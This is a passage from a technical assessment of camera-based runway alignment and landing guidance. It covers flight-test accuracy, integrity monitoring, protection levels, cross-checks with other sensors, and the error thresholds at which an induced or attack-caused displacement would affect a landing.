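The flight tests by Balduzzi and colleagues in March 2021 remain useful because they cover a complete system in flight. A Cessna 182 flew 18 approaches over two flights, with a 12.3-megapixel camera under its right wing taking six images per second. The tests are otherwise mainly of historical interest now. The FAA has continued its work since, and its *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) deals with a system at design assurance level A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

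The prototype's 0.3-degree agreement with the GPS track is hard to convert to metres because the result depends on where the angle is measured from. The display measured vertical deviation from a point 1,000 m beyond the threshold and sideways deviation from a point 2,000 m beyond it. If the 0.3 degrees refers to those deviations, it corresponds to about 10 m vertically and 15 m sideways at a distance of 860 m, rather than the 6 m measured from the aiming point. The GPS track itself had an assumed uncertainty of 10 m, so the tests could not show whether the system met a 4 m vertical requirement.

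Some of the other approaches had larger errors. On several, the height and distance estimates were wrong because the runway width in the database was slightly off, though the angles were correct. On two approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system flagged its estimate as unreliable and gave no guidance. On two approaches during the second flight, it tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The software for rejecting unfamiliar images was not yet running, and Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version easily catches the first of these errors.

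Their analysis of recorded images also found persistent errors. They excluded one runway from their error statistics because its consistent bias would have caused a vertical offset in the guidance. They suspected a lack of training data. Even on runways used in training, errors had to be about 3 seconds apart to count as independent. In 15 seconds, the camera takes 90 images but provides only about five independent measurements. Averaging them therefore reduces random error by a factor of about 2, rather than the factor of 9 that 90 independent images would give.

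Valentin and colleagues studied whether a system can estimate its own uncertainty. They simulated 300 camera positions between 4 and 6 km from a runway 3,500 m long and 60 m wide, added random errors to the corners, and calculated a position and its uncertainty with three methods. They measured calibration (whether the true position falls inside the stated bounds as often as it should) and sharpness (how narrow those bounds are), but did not report an average error in metres. All three methods were well calibrated when the corner errors followed a normal distribution. The fastest method (0.4 milliseconds), which uses the linear formula above, failed when a quarter of the errors came from a distribution three times as wide.

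They also tested corner errors that tended to point the same way, as they had seen in real sensor data. The software became overconfident if it treated these errors as independent. The example runway shows why. At 5,000 m, with the orientation known, independent one-pixel errors at the corners give a typical sideways error of 0.4 m, but one-pixel errors in the same direction at every corner give 0.8 m. An attack that shifts the whole runway is an extreme case of the same problem. The simulation also treated the camera's orientation as known, so it left out errors from confusing heading with position.

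In a separate test on real data from one approach, Valentin and colleagues filtered the estimates. The stated bounds became about half as wide and remained accurate for each direction separately, but not for all three together. An assessor who needs to bound sideways and vertical error together cannot rely on the separate bounds alone.

Klushyn and colleagues had far more real data, with over a million images from several airports, taken by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night, from 6,000 m out until touchdown. Differential GPS, which uses corrections from a ground station, supplied the reference positions. The network, a small version of YOLO-NAS-Pose, takes 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images. On the test images, its uncertainty estimates for the corners matched the actual errors in the image well.

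The match was worse after conversion to metres. Klushyn and colleagues give two reasons, both of which apply to any calculation of this kind. The linear formula becomes inaccurate at long range, where a small error in the image has a large and uneven effect on the calculated position. The calculation also treats the camera's focal length and mounting angle as exact, although both have small errors. The study gives example positions for individual frames but no overall error in metres, so it provides strong evidence about uncertainty in the image but little about whether the system meets a landing requirement.

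The clearest figures in metres come from a different kind of system, which tracks features from image to image to work out how the aircraft has moved. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source programs of this kind, VINS-Fusion and ORB-SLAM3, on simulated approaches with two forward-facing cameras 1 m apart and inertial sensors. Neither program was given the runway's coordinates. Each run started from the true position, orientation and velocity and received no further corrections. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true positions at the end of the run.

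| Airport | Program | After 15 s | After 20 s | After 25 s | After 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Pudong | VINS-Fusion | 3.7 m | 7.5 m | 12.7 m | 20.0 m |
| Shanghai Pudong | ORB-SLAM3 | 0.8 m | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Santa Monica | VINS-Fusion | 12.5 m | 20.2 m | 30.6 m | 40.5 m |
| Santa Monica | ORB-SLAM3 | 7.5 m | 10.7 m | 14.2 m | 18.5 m |
| Mykonos | VINS-Fusion | 9.6 m | 13.9 m | 18.4 m | 23.7 m |
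| Mykonos | ORB-SLAM3 | 1.4 m | 2.4 m | 3.8 m | 5.5 m |

The 72 runs repeat each combination three times with identical inputs, so they show that the programs are repeatable, not how much the error would vary between flights. The average excludes one run, with ORB-SLAM3 at Santa Monica, that stopped early. The errors combine all three directions, so an assessor cannot compare them directly with separate horizontal and vertical limits. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that either program meets an approach requirement.

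The second camera helps little at these distances. The focal length is about 960 pixels, so each pixel covers 1.04 milliradians, nearly eight times as much as in the 25 mm example. An object 860 m away shifts by only 1.1 pixels between the two images, and one 2,000 m away by about half a pixel. A small error in matching the images therefore causes a large error in distance.

A system that uses known runway corners calculates a new position from each image, and a given pixel error causes a smaller position error in metres as the aircraft gets closer. If an attack on the corners stops, the next correct image gives a correct position, although a filter may take a few seconds to catch up. A program that adds up movements from a starting point does not get this correction, so a position error from early in the approach can remain until touchdown.

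## Whether on-board integrity checks would notice the error

The crew may have only seconds to notice a false position, so it helps if the equipment detects the error first. Vision software can sometimes do this because four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the camera's pose (its position and orientation) has only six unknowns. If the network misplaces a corner, usually no pose fits all eight coordinates, and the software can detect the error from the remaining mismatch.

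Satellite receivers use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to find a satellite whose signal disagrees with the others. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAIM to runway images.

### Comparing the corners with the known runway

For each corner k, the network predicts a horizontal position uₖ and a vertical position vₖ in the image, with a standard deviation for each. For each camera pose it tries, the software adds up the squared mismatches between these positions and the projections of the known corners, weighted by the predicted uncertainty:

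q = Σ [ (uₖ − u′ₖ)² ÷ σᵤₖ² + (vₖ − v′ₖ)² ÷ σᵥₖ² ]

Here u′ₖ and v′ₖ are the projected positions, and σᵤₖ and σᵥₖ are the network's standard deviations, all in pixels. The estimate is the pose that minimizes q, and the test statistic is that minimum value.

If the corner errors are independent and normally distributed, with the predicted standard deviations, q follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard normal variables. It has 2n − m degrees of freedom, where n is the number of corners and m is the number of unknowns. Four corners leave 2 degrees of freedom if the software estimates the full pose, and 5 if inertial sensors supply the orientation. The software rejects the estimate if q > T, where the threshold T satisfies

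P(χ² > T) = accepted probability of a false alarm

and χ² is a chi-squared variable with 2n − m degrees of freedom. For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per image, T is 23.0 with 2 degrees of freedom and 30.9 with 5. If the standard deviations are 1 pixel, a remaining mismatch of 5 pixels in one coordinate adds 25 to q, enough to exceed the lower threshold by itself. (The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper has the accept and reject decisions the wrong way round.)

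When the full pose is unknown, the test checks very little. Almost any four points in an image could be the corners of a parallelogram seen from some viewpoint. With 2 degrees of freedom, the test checks only whether that parallelogram has right angles and the runway's known ratio of length to width. A false set of corners passes if it looks like the same runway seen from a different place.

### Results on runway images

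Valentin and colleagues trained three networks on 10,093 images from the LARD dataset and tested them on another 1,261. With an output layer designed to locate points precisely, the networks' average corner errors were 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5 pixels. With a conventional output layer, the errors were 1.5, 2.5 and 10.6 pixels.

The errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels are measured in a 224 × 224 crop. If the runway does not fit in the crop, the software first halves the image size, repeatedly if necessary. The example runway measures 385 × 399 pixels at a distance of 860 m, so one halving is enough. The errors then become 1.0 to 1.6 pixels in the original image, or 0.12 to 0.19 m at the threshold.

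The accuracy may be lower at unfamiliar airports. Valentin and colleagues divided the images at random, so pictures of one runway could appear in both the training and test sets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset but kept all images of a runway in the same set, because they are too similar to give a fair test if split between training and testing.

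The predicted uncertainties were close to the actual errors, though Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that increase, if every error is 20% larger than predicted, the test's false-alarm rate with 2 degrees of freedom rises from 1 in 100,000 images to about 1 in 3,000.

To see whether the test detects faults, they started from a real failure in which the network placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. They recalculated q for all the test images with a displacement of that size, and the values for the faulty cases were clearly separate from those for the normal ones. They did not report a detection rate for a particular threshold.

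Detection depends on the geometry. For the example camera and runway at 860 m, moving the far end 184 m closer shifts its corners about 6 pixels vertically and makes it look 4 pixels wider. With a corner-error standard deviation of 1 pixel and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the test detects this fault in more than 99% of images if inertial sensors supply the orientation. If the software also estimates orientation, small changes in its pitch and height estimates account for the vertical shift, and the test detects the fault in only about 5% of images. The height estimate is then wrong by less than 1 m, so missing this fault would do little harm.

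### Errors that leave no mismatch

The test becomes weaker as the corner errors become more alike. Valentin and colleagues point out that if the errors are perfectly correlated across the corners, the mismatch can disappear and the fault becomes undetectable. For example, when every corner moves sideways by the same number of pixels, a small turn of the camera explains the whole shift.

A separate heading sensor rules out that explanation. The table shows the sideways position error that such a uniform shift can cause before the test detects it in half of the images. The values assume an exact orientation, independent 1-pixel noise and the threshold of 30.9.

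| Distance to threshold | Uniform shift of the corners | Resulting sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| 860 m | 4.8 pixels | 0.7 m |
| 2,000 m | 6.6 pixels | 2.2 m |
| 5,000 m | 11.5 pixels | 9.1 m |

The check is strict close to the runway. If the shift persists, the software also has several chances to detect it. With five independent measurements in 15 seconds, a fault that has a 50% chance of passing each test would pass all five about 3% of the time.

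An attack is harder to detect than a uniform shift if it moves the near and far corners in the proportions that a real displacement would produce. In that case, q stays at its normal level even when the orientation is known, regardless of the size of the displacement or the number of images. Satellite navigation has the same weakness. According to *GNSS Spoofing Detection*, false signals can pass simple RAIM checks if they are all consistent with the same false position.

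The same network predicts both the corners and their standard deviations, which is another weakness. If an attack causes the network to predict larger standard deviations, the same mismatch produces a smaller q. A system that also limits the position's uncertainty would reject some of these estimates.

### A bound on the undetected error

A position estimate that passes the test can still be wrong. A protection level bounds the error for a chosen set of faults, and the system may use the estimate only if that level is below the alert limit. Bruvik and colleagues derived protection levels for runway corners by adapting the method used in satellite navigation.

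Their derivation uses a matrix H that gives the movement of each corner coordinate for a small change in each pose unknown, divided by that coordinate's standard deviation. A fault f, in the same units, changes the estimated pose by H†f, where H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. The part of the fault that the pose cannot absorb is f − HH†f, and this is all that the test can detect. For direction j, the ratio

g = |(H†f)ⱼ| ÷ ‖f − HH†f‖

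gives the position error per unit of detectable mismatch. A fault that the pose absorbs completely makes the denominator zero, so g has no upper limit. As Bruvik and colleagues state, the protection level is therefore infinite unless the designer restricts which faults can occur.

They restrict the faults to a few corners at a time and find the worst fault for each combination. The protection level is

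PL = g_max × λ + k × σ

where g_max is the largest g for any of those faults, and λ is the size of mismatch that the test misses with the maximum permitted probability. The second term covers ordinary noise. In it, σ is the standard deviation of the estimated position in direction j, and k depends on the share of the risk assigned to fault-free operation.

In their main example, they permit a total risk of 1 in 100,000 and assume each corner is faulty in 1 image in 10,000. They assign half of the risk to ordinary noise, which makes k about 4.6. The other half covers faults in any of the four corners, which have a combined probability of 4 in 10,000. The test may therefore miss up to 0.000005 ÷ 0.0004 = 1.25% of faults, which makes λ about 7.0 with 2 degrees of freedom.

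Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3,000 m long and 50 m wide, seen through a camera with the same lens and pixel size as the example camera. They gave the four corners independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The table shows the protection levels 2 km from the runway on a 3-degree approach, with the Category I alert limits for comparison.

| Direction | Orientation also estimated | Orientation known | Category I alert limit |
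|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | between 24 and 52 m | about 2.5 m | 40 m |
| Vertical | between 24 and 52 m | about 6 m | 10 to 35 m |
| Along the approach | over 700 m | just under 140 m | 40 m |

If the camera has to supply the orientation, the vertical protection level is more than twice the strictest alert limit, so the system would be unavailable for an approach that uses that limit. If the orientation is already known, the sideways and vertical protection levels are well within the Category I limits. In both cases, the protection level along the approach exceeds the 40 m limit if the assessor applies that limit in every horizontal direction, as is done for satellite navigation.

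The figures for known orientation assume that the orientation is exact. A heading error of 0.1 degrees moves the estimated position sideways by about 4 m at this distance, more than the 2.5 m protection level. The mismatch test would usually detect an error of that size, but a small camera misalignment could then make the system unavailable. A usable protection level has to include errors from the inertial sensors and the camera mounting.

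The risk of 1 in 100,000 is also 50 times the Category I limit of 2 in 10 million, and that limit covers a whole approach, while the calculation covers a single estimate. Using the Category I limit in the formula raises the protection levels by only about a fifth, because normal distributions have thin tails. The vertical level with known orientation, for example, rises from 6 m to about 7 m. The assumption about which faults can occur affects the protection levels much more.

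With four corners and an unknown orientation, the method covers a fault in only one corner at a time, because the remaining three provide just enough information to calculate a pose. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes the same single-fault assumption in early RAIM methods for satellites. The assumption is harder to justify for a camera, because a network that mistakes a marking for the end of the runway misplaces two corners together. The 184 m failure was of this kind, so the protection level for four corners does not cover it, even though the test detected it.

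More keypoints help with isolated faults. At 1 km, using 20 keypoints instead of 4 reduces the protection level along the approach from over 400 m to about 32 m. With at least five keypoints, the method can also cover two simultaneous faults.

### Deliberate faults

The calculation assumes that corner faults are rare and independent. An attack can break both assumptions, but the loss of independence matters more.

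If an attack on one corner were certain, rather than having a probability of 1 in 10,000, the permitted probability of missing it would fall to 5 in a million. This would raise λ from 7.0 to about 9.2, so the part of the protection level that covers faults would grow by about a third. The system could still give a useful bound as long as the attack affected only one corner.

No such adjustment helps if an attack moves all the corners consistently. The method doesn't cover this fault, so the software can report a protection level of a few metres while the true error is much larger. Adding keypoints doesn't solve this if the attack moves them too. An assessor should therefore treat the protection level as a bound only on the error from faults the method covers, and establish separately whether an attack can produce other faults.

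The assumed rarity of faults has a larger effect in designs that rely on it to relax the test. Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, divide the Category I integrity risk for a system that combines a camera with inertial sensors. They allow 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach for undetected vision faults. (The article prints 10⁻⁸ at one point, but only 10⁻⁷ agrees with its total.) They assume that such a fault occurs in 1.6 approaches out of 10,000:

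permitted missed detections = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ = 1 in 1,000

If an attack is certain on an approach, the same risk limit would allow the test to miss only 1.6 faults in 10 million. Even the rate for natural faults is uncertain. Thys and colleagues note that cameras lack the decades of operating experience behind satellite navigation, and Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring corner fault rates to future work.

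### Other checks on the image

Software can also check for signs that the network is unreliable, without calculating a position. Dario and colleagues tested three such monitors with a YOLO runway detector. One uses separate position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is within the region the detector was designed for. Another checks for images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. The third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections during training.

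The detector made an error in 20% of 2,212 synthetic images, counting any box with an IoU below 0.7 as wrong. Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the images with errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images in which the detector was right. Dario and colleagues conclude that this loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

They did not test attacks, but they classify adversarial images as errors on inputs that otherwise resemble the training data, which the third monitor is meant to catch. By itself, that monitor rejected 20% of the wrong detections and 8% of the correct ones. The image-property monitor worked well against heavy blur and noise, but often by rejecting nearly every image. A subtle attack might change the properties it checks very little.

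The position monitor is too coarse to detect a displaced runway. It accepts aircraft up to 4 degrees to either side of the approach path, which is about 140 m at a distance of 2,000 m. It also checks only where the aircraft is, without comparing that position with the camera's result.

### Comparing the camera with other sensors

A position from an independent source can expose an error that is perfectly consistent within the image. If the camera places the aircraft on the centreline and satellite navigation places it 15 m to the right, at least one of them is wrong, even if the runway corners fit well.

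The size of error that such a comparison detects depends on the noise in both sources. Suppose that the system accepts one false alarm in 100,000 comparisons and must detect 999 faults out of 1,000. For normally distributed errors, the smallest fault it can detect this reliably is

detectable error = (4.4 + 3.1) × √(σ_camera² + σ_other²)

where σ_camera and σ_other are the standard deviations of the two positions in the direction of interest. The number 4.4 sets the alarm threshold, and 3.1 provides the margin needed to detect the fault. With a camera standard deviation of 0.5 m, the results are:

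| 95% accuracy of the other source | Smallest error detected reliably |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 m |
| 4 m (strictest vertical requirement for Category I) | 16 m |
| 16 m (horizontal requirement for Category I, all sideways) | 61 m |

A position source that only just meets the Category I requirement is a weak check on a camera, especially for sideways errors. Satellite positions are often much more accurate than required. With the corrected GPS used in the 1994 Boeing 737 tests, comparing the camera's position with the GPS position could detect errors of about 4 m, and the main limit would be the camera's noise.

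An ILS receiver provides a similar check at airports that have ILS. The software can compare the two positions numerically and detect differences too small for a pilot to see on the needle. But a Category I localizer may be up to 10.5 m out of alignment at the threshold, so an alarm limit tighter than that could cause false alarms at some airports.

Altimeters can check only height. If the ground before the runway is uneven, software that uses a radio altimeter also needs a terrain profile. The design by Thys and colleagues uses a barometric altimeter, which calculates height from air pressure. An error of 1 hectopascal in the pressure setting changes the indicated height by about 8 m, so this check could easily miss a 10 m height error.

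Inertial sensors are always available and need no outside signal. They measure acceleration and rotation, so they detect sudden changes in position well. The strongest evidence comes from research on satellite spoofing. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017) simulated an attack on a Boeing 747 during final approach in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*. Their monitor predicts each satellite measurement from the inertial data, adds up the squared differences over time, and again compares the total with a chi-squared threshold.

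The monitor detected the attack easily unless the attacker could track the aircraft with near-perfect accuracy and no delay. Gusts and autopilot commands constantly move the aircraft slightly. The inertial sensors record these movements, but a false satellite signal matches them only if the attacker knows the aircraft's exact motion. Slowly growing errors were the hardest to detect. Kujur, Khanafseh and Pervan (2024) describe a newer monitor with a time window that designers can adjust to achieve a required probability of missed detection.

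This result applies only partly to cameras. If an attack adds a constant offset to the apparent runway position, the rest of the image still shifts with every gust and turn, so the camera's output contains the aircraft's true motion plus the offset. This resembles the near-perfect tracking that Tanıl and colleagues considered unrealistic for an attack on satellite navigation. The inertial sensors can reveal when the offset appears or changes, but not an offset that was there from the start.

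A correct starting position makes the inertial check much stronger. Suppose that satellite navigation supplies one 5,000 m from the threshold, and that the inertial system then has a velocity error of 0.05 m/s and an acceleration error of 0.0005 m/s². Its position drifts by

drift = 0.05 × t + ½ × 0.0005 × t²

metres after t seconds, which is 1.7 m after 30 seconds and 4.7 m after 70 seconds, close to the threshold. A 10 m shift in the camera's position would stand out even if it grew slowly, provided that the software keeps an inertial position that the camera does not correct. If the filter continually adjusts the inertial position to match the camera, a slow error moves both and the difference stays small.

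The second position must also be calculated without camera data. Thys and colleagues propose calculating position twice in parallel, once from satellite, inertial and barometric data and once from camera, inertial and barometric data. They separate the two mainly to keep camera faults from affecting the satellite-based position, but this also allows the two positions to be compared. Researchers at TU Braunschweig do the reverse, using an independent optical position to check satellite navigation during landing.

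The camera's position estimate arrives late because images take time to process, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s travels 7 m along the approach in 0.1 seconds. The software must therefore compare positions from the same instant. *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* describes a filter that handles such delays and reports simulation tests of it.

Testing these comparisons against faults requires continuous camera and inertial recordings with a known true position. Zhu and colleagues designed their simulator to supply such recordings, with controlled sensor errors, because LARD and similar datasets lack them. The simulator does not calculate protection levels.

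When two sources disagree, the system can detect an error but cannot identify which source is wrong, so the safe response is usually to go around. A third source, if available, may show which one is faulty. In the design by Thys and colleagues, the camera-based position takes over when satellite navigation fails, and the system does not indicate to the crew which of the two is in use. If satellite navigation has failed and the airport has no ILS, only the inertial sensors and the altimeters remain to check the camera.

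## How large an induced error must be to matter

An attack that gets past every on-board check may still cause an error too small to affect the landing. To judge whether the error matters, an assessor has to compare it with a limit, and the right limit depends on how the attack changes the camera's output.

### Choosing the limit

If the attack shifts the detected position of the runway, the assessor can compare the induced error with the alert limit to determine whether the system had to issue a warning, and with the touchdown limits to determine whether the landing would have been acceptable.

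If the system loses the runway and reports the loss, there is no position error to measure, and the relevant requirement is continuity. For a Category I satellite approach, the chance of losing guidance in any 15 seconds must be no more than 8 in a million. The last 5,000 m takes about five such periods, so the requirement allows guidance to be lost on about 1 approach in 25,000. An attack that hid the runway on 1 approach in 1,000 would cause losses at 25 times that rate.

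ICAO bases this limit only on the risk of a missed approach, which it regards as a normal operation in Category I. It also treats each aircraft as independent, but notes that the limit may need to be stricter if one failure affects two runways at once. An attack that hides the runway from every arriving aircraft raises the same concern. In Category III, crews need guidance for longer. The highest grade of localizer may fail in at most 2 of every million 30-second periods, each about the time an aircraft takes to descend from a height of 200 ft, land and slow to taxi speed.

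If the system loses the runway without reporting the loss, the aircraft continues on old or extrapolated guidance. The assessor should measure how far the aircraft drifts and treat that drift as a displacement.

Accuracy figures do not show whether the system has chosen the right runway. A system could follow a taxiway to within 1 m. ILS reduces this risk by having each localizer transmit two or three letters in Morse code that identify the runway and direction of approach, but a camera receives no such signal. The assessor should therefore count how often the system selects the wrong surface and treat every undetected case as hazardous.

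### What the 95% accuracy figure can show

An induced error larger than the 95% accuracy figure makes the guidance worse than crews normally experience. This matches the purpose of the figure, which ICAO sets to ensure that pilots accept the system. In Category I the figure is also tighter than the alert limit, so smaller effects exceed it.

The figure describes ordinary error, not the point at which error becomes dangerous. ICAO notes that an error can stay above the figure for an entire approach because satellite errors change slowly. The vertical range of 4 to 6 m is not a danger threshold either. Several groups derived different values from the ILS standards, and ICAO adopted the lowest as the cautious end of the range.

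The 16 m sideways accuracy figure can also be too loose. On a 30 m wide runway, an A320-sized aircraft 12 m off the centreline would be within it, but its outer wheels would be on the grass.

The 4 m vertical figure is more useful for screening because ICAO links it to the effect on the landing. ICAO's guidance for designers of satellite augmentation systems grades vertical navigation errors in Category I. The last column gives the corresponding shift in the touchdown point on a 3-degree path.

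| Vertical error | Expected effect | Shift along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4 m | equivalent to a Category I ILS, with acceptable touchdown | up to 76 m |
| 4 to 10 m | a safe landing with acceptable touchdown, or a go-around | 76 to 191 m |
| 10 to 15 m | touchdown may suffer and crew workload may rise | 191 to 286 m |
| over 15 m | much smaller safety margin in some configurations | over 286 m |

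These grades assume that a pilot completes the landing by eye. The same guidance suggests that the probability of a system failure causing an error above 15 m should be below 1 in 100,000. That probability accounts for how rarely the failure occurs, so it doesn't help judge an approach on which an attack is already under way. ICAO also advises against flying an approach if its specific risk is known to exceed the integrity requirement, even if the average risk is acceptable.

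### Thresholds for each type of approach

The table gives the smallest induced error that exceeds each limit. The landing columns assume that the aircraft is displaced by the full error, with no other flying error. The first three rows use an A320-sized aircraft and a 45 m wide runway. The last row uses a light aircraft whose outer wheels are 1.3 m from its centreline, on a runway 23 m wide and 1,000 m long.

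| Approach | Sideways: normal accuracy | Sideways: alert or shutdown | Sideways: wheels leave the runway | Vertical: normal accuracy | Vertical: alert or shutdown | Vertical: touchdown outside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 16 m | 40 m | 18 m | 4 m | 10 m | 13 m low or 27 m high |
| Category II | 7.5 m | 7.5 m | 18 m | 2.3 m | 2.3 m low or 3 m high | 13 m low or 27 m high |
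| Category III | 3 m | 6 m | 18 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m low or 3 m high | 13 m low or 27 m high |
| Light aircraft, by eye | – | – | 10 m | – | – | 8 m low or 18 m high |

The Category I accuracy and alert figures come from the satellite requirements. The Category II and III rows use the ILS alignment tolerances and shutdown limits, with the vertical angles converted to metres at a height of 30 m.

The touchdown zone, from 60 m to 823 m past the threshold, comes from the rules for automatic landing, so for a landing flown by hand it is only a point of comparison. The light aircraft has no comparable limits. Its figures come from geometry, on the assumption that it aims 150 m past the threshold and needs 500 m to stop.

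The accuracy figures apply at the lowest height of the operation. A sideways error of 25 m at a distance of 5,000 m therefore does not breach the 16 m requirement if it shrinks enough as the aircraft descends.

In Category I, a sideways error between 18 m and 40 m would put the wheels off the runway but needs no warning. In Categories II and III, the ILS shuts down well before the error reaches 18 m.

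The table uses 10 m for the Category I vertical alert limit, which corresponds to the performance of ILS monitors at a height of 60 m. ICAO allows up to 35 m, but that limit means only that an aircraft with a constant error of that size would still clear obstacles, and it assumes that the crew use a barometric altimeter to tell when they reach decision height. According to ICAO, satellite systems approved for the larger limit do not produce sustained errors of that size. An attack on a camera might produce them, so 10 m is the safer choice.

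### Sideways error and runway width

The wheels reach the runway edge when

sideways error = runway width ÷ 2 − distance from the aircraft's centreline to its outer wheels

In a post on a pilots' forum, Neupielot (2013) gives the A320's wheel span as 7.59 m but suspects that the figure leaves out the outer wheels. Half of that span is 3.8 m. Adding about 0.7 m for the outer wheel of each pair gives the 4.5 m used so far. A formal assessment should take the figure from the manufacturer. On a 45 m runway, the calculation is

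45 ÷ 2 − 4.5 = 18 m

| Runway width | Aircraft | Outer wheels from aircraft centreline | Error that puts the wheels at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | A320-sized | 4.5 m | 25.5 m |
| 45 m | A320-sized | 4.5 m | 18 m |
| 45 m | wheel span of almost 15 m | 7.5 m | 15 m |
| 30 m | A320-sized | 4.5 m | 10.5 m |
| 23 m | light aircraft | 1.3 m | 10.2 m |
| 18 m | light aircraft | 1.3 m | 7.7 m |

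According to ICAO's *Aerodrome Design Manual*, the standard runway width for large aircraft with a wheel span of 9 to 15 m fell from 60 m to 45 m after studies of real landings found that aircraft strayed less from the centreline than ICAO had assumed. The studies covered ordinary landings, however, and a constant induced error could use up much of the remaining margin.

Wind and the autopilot add random error, so a smaller induced error can make some landings unacceptable. For an A320-sized aircraft on a 45 m runway, the FAA's touchdown limit corresponds to 16.8 m from the centreline, slightly less than the 18 m at which the wheels reach the runway edge. The next table shows the constant induced error at which a given fraction of landings exceed 16.8 m. A standard deviation of 2 m in the random error corresponds to the Boeing 737 tests at a height of 50 ft, and 3.4 m is the largest that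 the touchdown limit permits without an attack.

| Standard deviation of random error | 1 landing in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 8.3 m | 12.1 m | 16.8 m |
| 3.4 m | 2.3 m | 8.9 m | 16.8 m |

The 1 in 100,000 column is the most useful for certification because EASA accepts that rate both in its worst-case test and as a success criterion for a particular runway. At that rate, an autoland system that flies as precisely as the 737 can tolerate a constant error of about 8 m, while one that only just meets the touchdown limit can tolerate about 2 m.

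On a 30 m runway with the same 1.5 m margin at the edge, the limit falls to 9 m. With a standard deviation of 2 m, about 7 landings in a million would exceed that limit even without an attack, compared with the permitted 1 in a million. Such a system would need more precise guidance or a different limit before any allowance for an attack.

Airlines may apply a tighter limit to individual landings. On the form from the Civil Aviation Authority of Kosovo, an automatic landing counts as successful only if the outer wheels touch down no further out than the edge of the touchdown zone lights, which lie within the runway.

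### Height error and the touchdown point

If the aircraft flies parallel to the correct 3-degree path but too high or too low, its touchdown point moves by

shift along the runway = height error ÷ tan 3° = 19 × height error

The correct path meets the ground 300 m past the threshold. The near end of the touchdown zone is 240 m before that point, which corresponds to 240 ÷ 19.1 = 12.6 m. The far end is 523 m beyond it, which corresponds to 523 ÷ 19.1 = 27.4 m. The main table rounds these to 13 m and 27 m.

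The flare changes this simple estimate by carrying the aircraft further along the runway. If the aircraft normally touches down 440 m past the threshold, in the middle of the zone, the limits become about 20 m in either direction. However, the wheels hang below the antenna that follows the path. ICAO allows for a height difference of up to 5.8 m at the threshold, which moves touchdown 111 m closer to it. For a large aircraft, the two effects roughly cancel.

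The conversion applies whether or not the flare uses the camera. If it does, an aircraft 5 m lower than the camera indicates also starts the flare 1.4 seconds late and may land hard.

Being too low is often more dangerous than being too high by the same amount. EASA's list of features found at airports used for automatic landing includes a sea wall 60 m before the threshold, where the ground steps up 6 m to threshold level. On the correct path, the antenna is 18.1 m above threshold level at that point. The wheels may be 5.8 m lower, in which case they would clear the wall by 12.3 m. An aircraft 10 m too low would then clear it by about 2 m, and one 13 m too low would hit it.

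If the aircraft is too high, it touches down farther along the runway and has less of it left to stop in. EASA bases the required landing distance partly on the average touchdown point plus three standard deviations. For a system that only just meets the touchdown limits, three standard deviations are about 240 m. A height error of 10 m uses up 191 m of that distance.

The 19-to-1 conversion does not apply if the error is a constant angle measured from the aiming point. An error of 10 m at a height of 60 m then shrinks to about 2.6 m at the threshold and disappears at the aiming point. Before converting an error measured on one image, an assessor needs to know whether it stays constant in metres or in angle.

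### Objections to using radio-navigation limits

Camera errors behave differently from radio navigation errors. ILS errors are fairly repeatable, so inspectors can measure them during a short flight and assume that the accuracy will last. Satellite errors change over hours, so ICAO relies on analysis instead of short measurements. A camera's error depends on light, weather and the appearance of the runway, so neither method can be applied directly. Neural networks also lack the fault records that support satellite navigation, as Bruvik and colleagues note. These differences are a strong objection to claims that a camera meets an accuracy limit, but they do not change how much displacement an aircraft can tolerate.

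Another objection is that alert limits partly reflect the monitoring equipment. ICAO attributes the range from 10 m to 35 m to differences between ILS and satellite monitoring. A camera with a different kind of monitor might justify a different limit. Its developer would need an analysis like the one required for satellite systems with a limit above 10 m, including evidence about the errors that remain during the visual part of the approach.

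The limits may be stricter than necessary for a camera used in clear weather. Pilots routinely land by eye without demonstrating a vertical accuracy of 4 m, and a display that only assists them could be useful with larger errors. This argument holds only if the pilot is looking outside and can ignore the display, so it does not apply to a camera that steers the aircraft to touchdown.

Thresholds derived from simulations with perfect guidance may also be too loose, because a vision system adds disturbances of its own. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, a simulated aircraft could tolerate some sideways and height deviation and still meet its landing specifications. Adding the vision system narrowed both ranges by about a quarter. It also blurred the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable deviations, because the vision errors were hard to predict. An assessor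 should therefore repeat the simulations with the camera's ordinary errors included.

The landing limits are the easiest to justify applying to a camera, because they depend on the position of the runway edge, which is the same whichever sensor guides the aircraft.

### How long the error must last

An error that begins later must be larger to have the same effect, because the aircraft has less time to follow it. The table shows the sideways error needed to displace the aircraft by 18 m at the aiming point, if the error begins suddenly and stays constant. It uses the earlier model with a time constant of 10 seconds.

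| Height when the error begins | Time to aiming point | Share of the error that the aircraft follows | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 41 s | 98% | 18 m |
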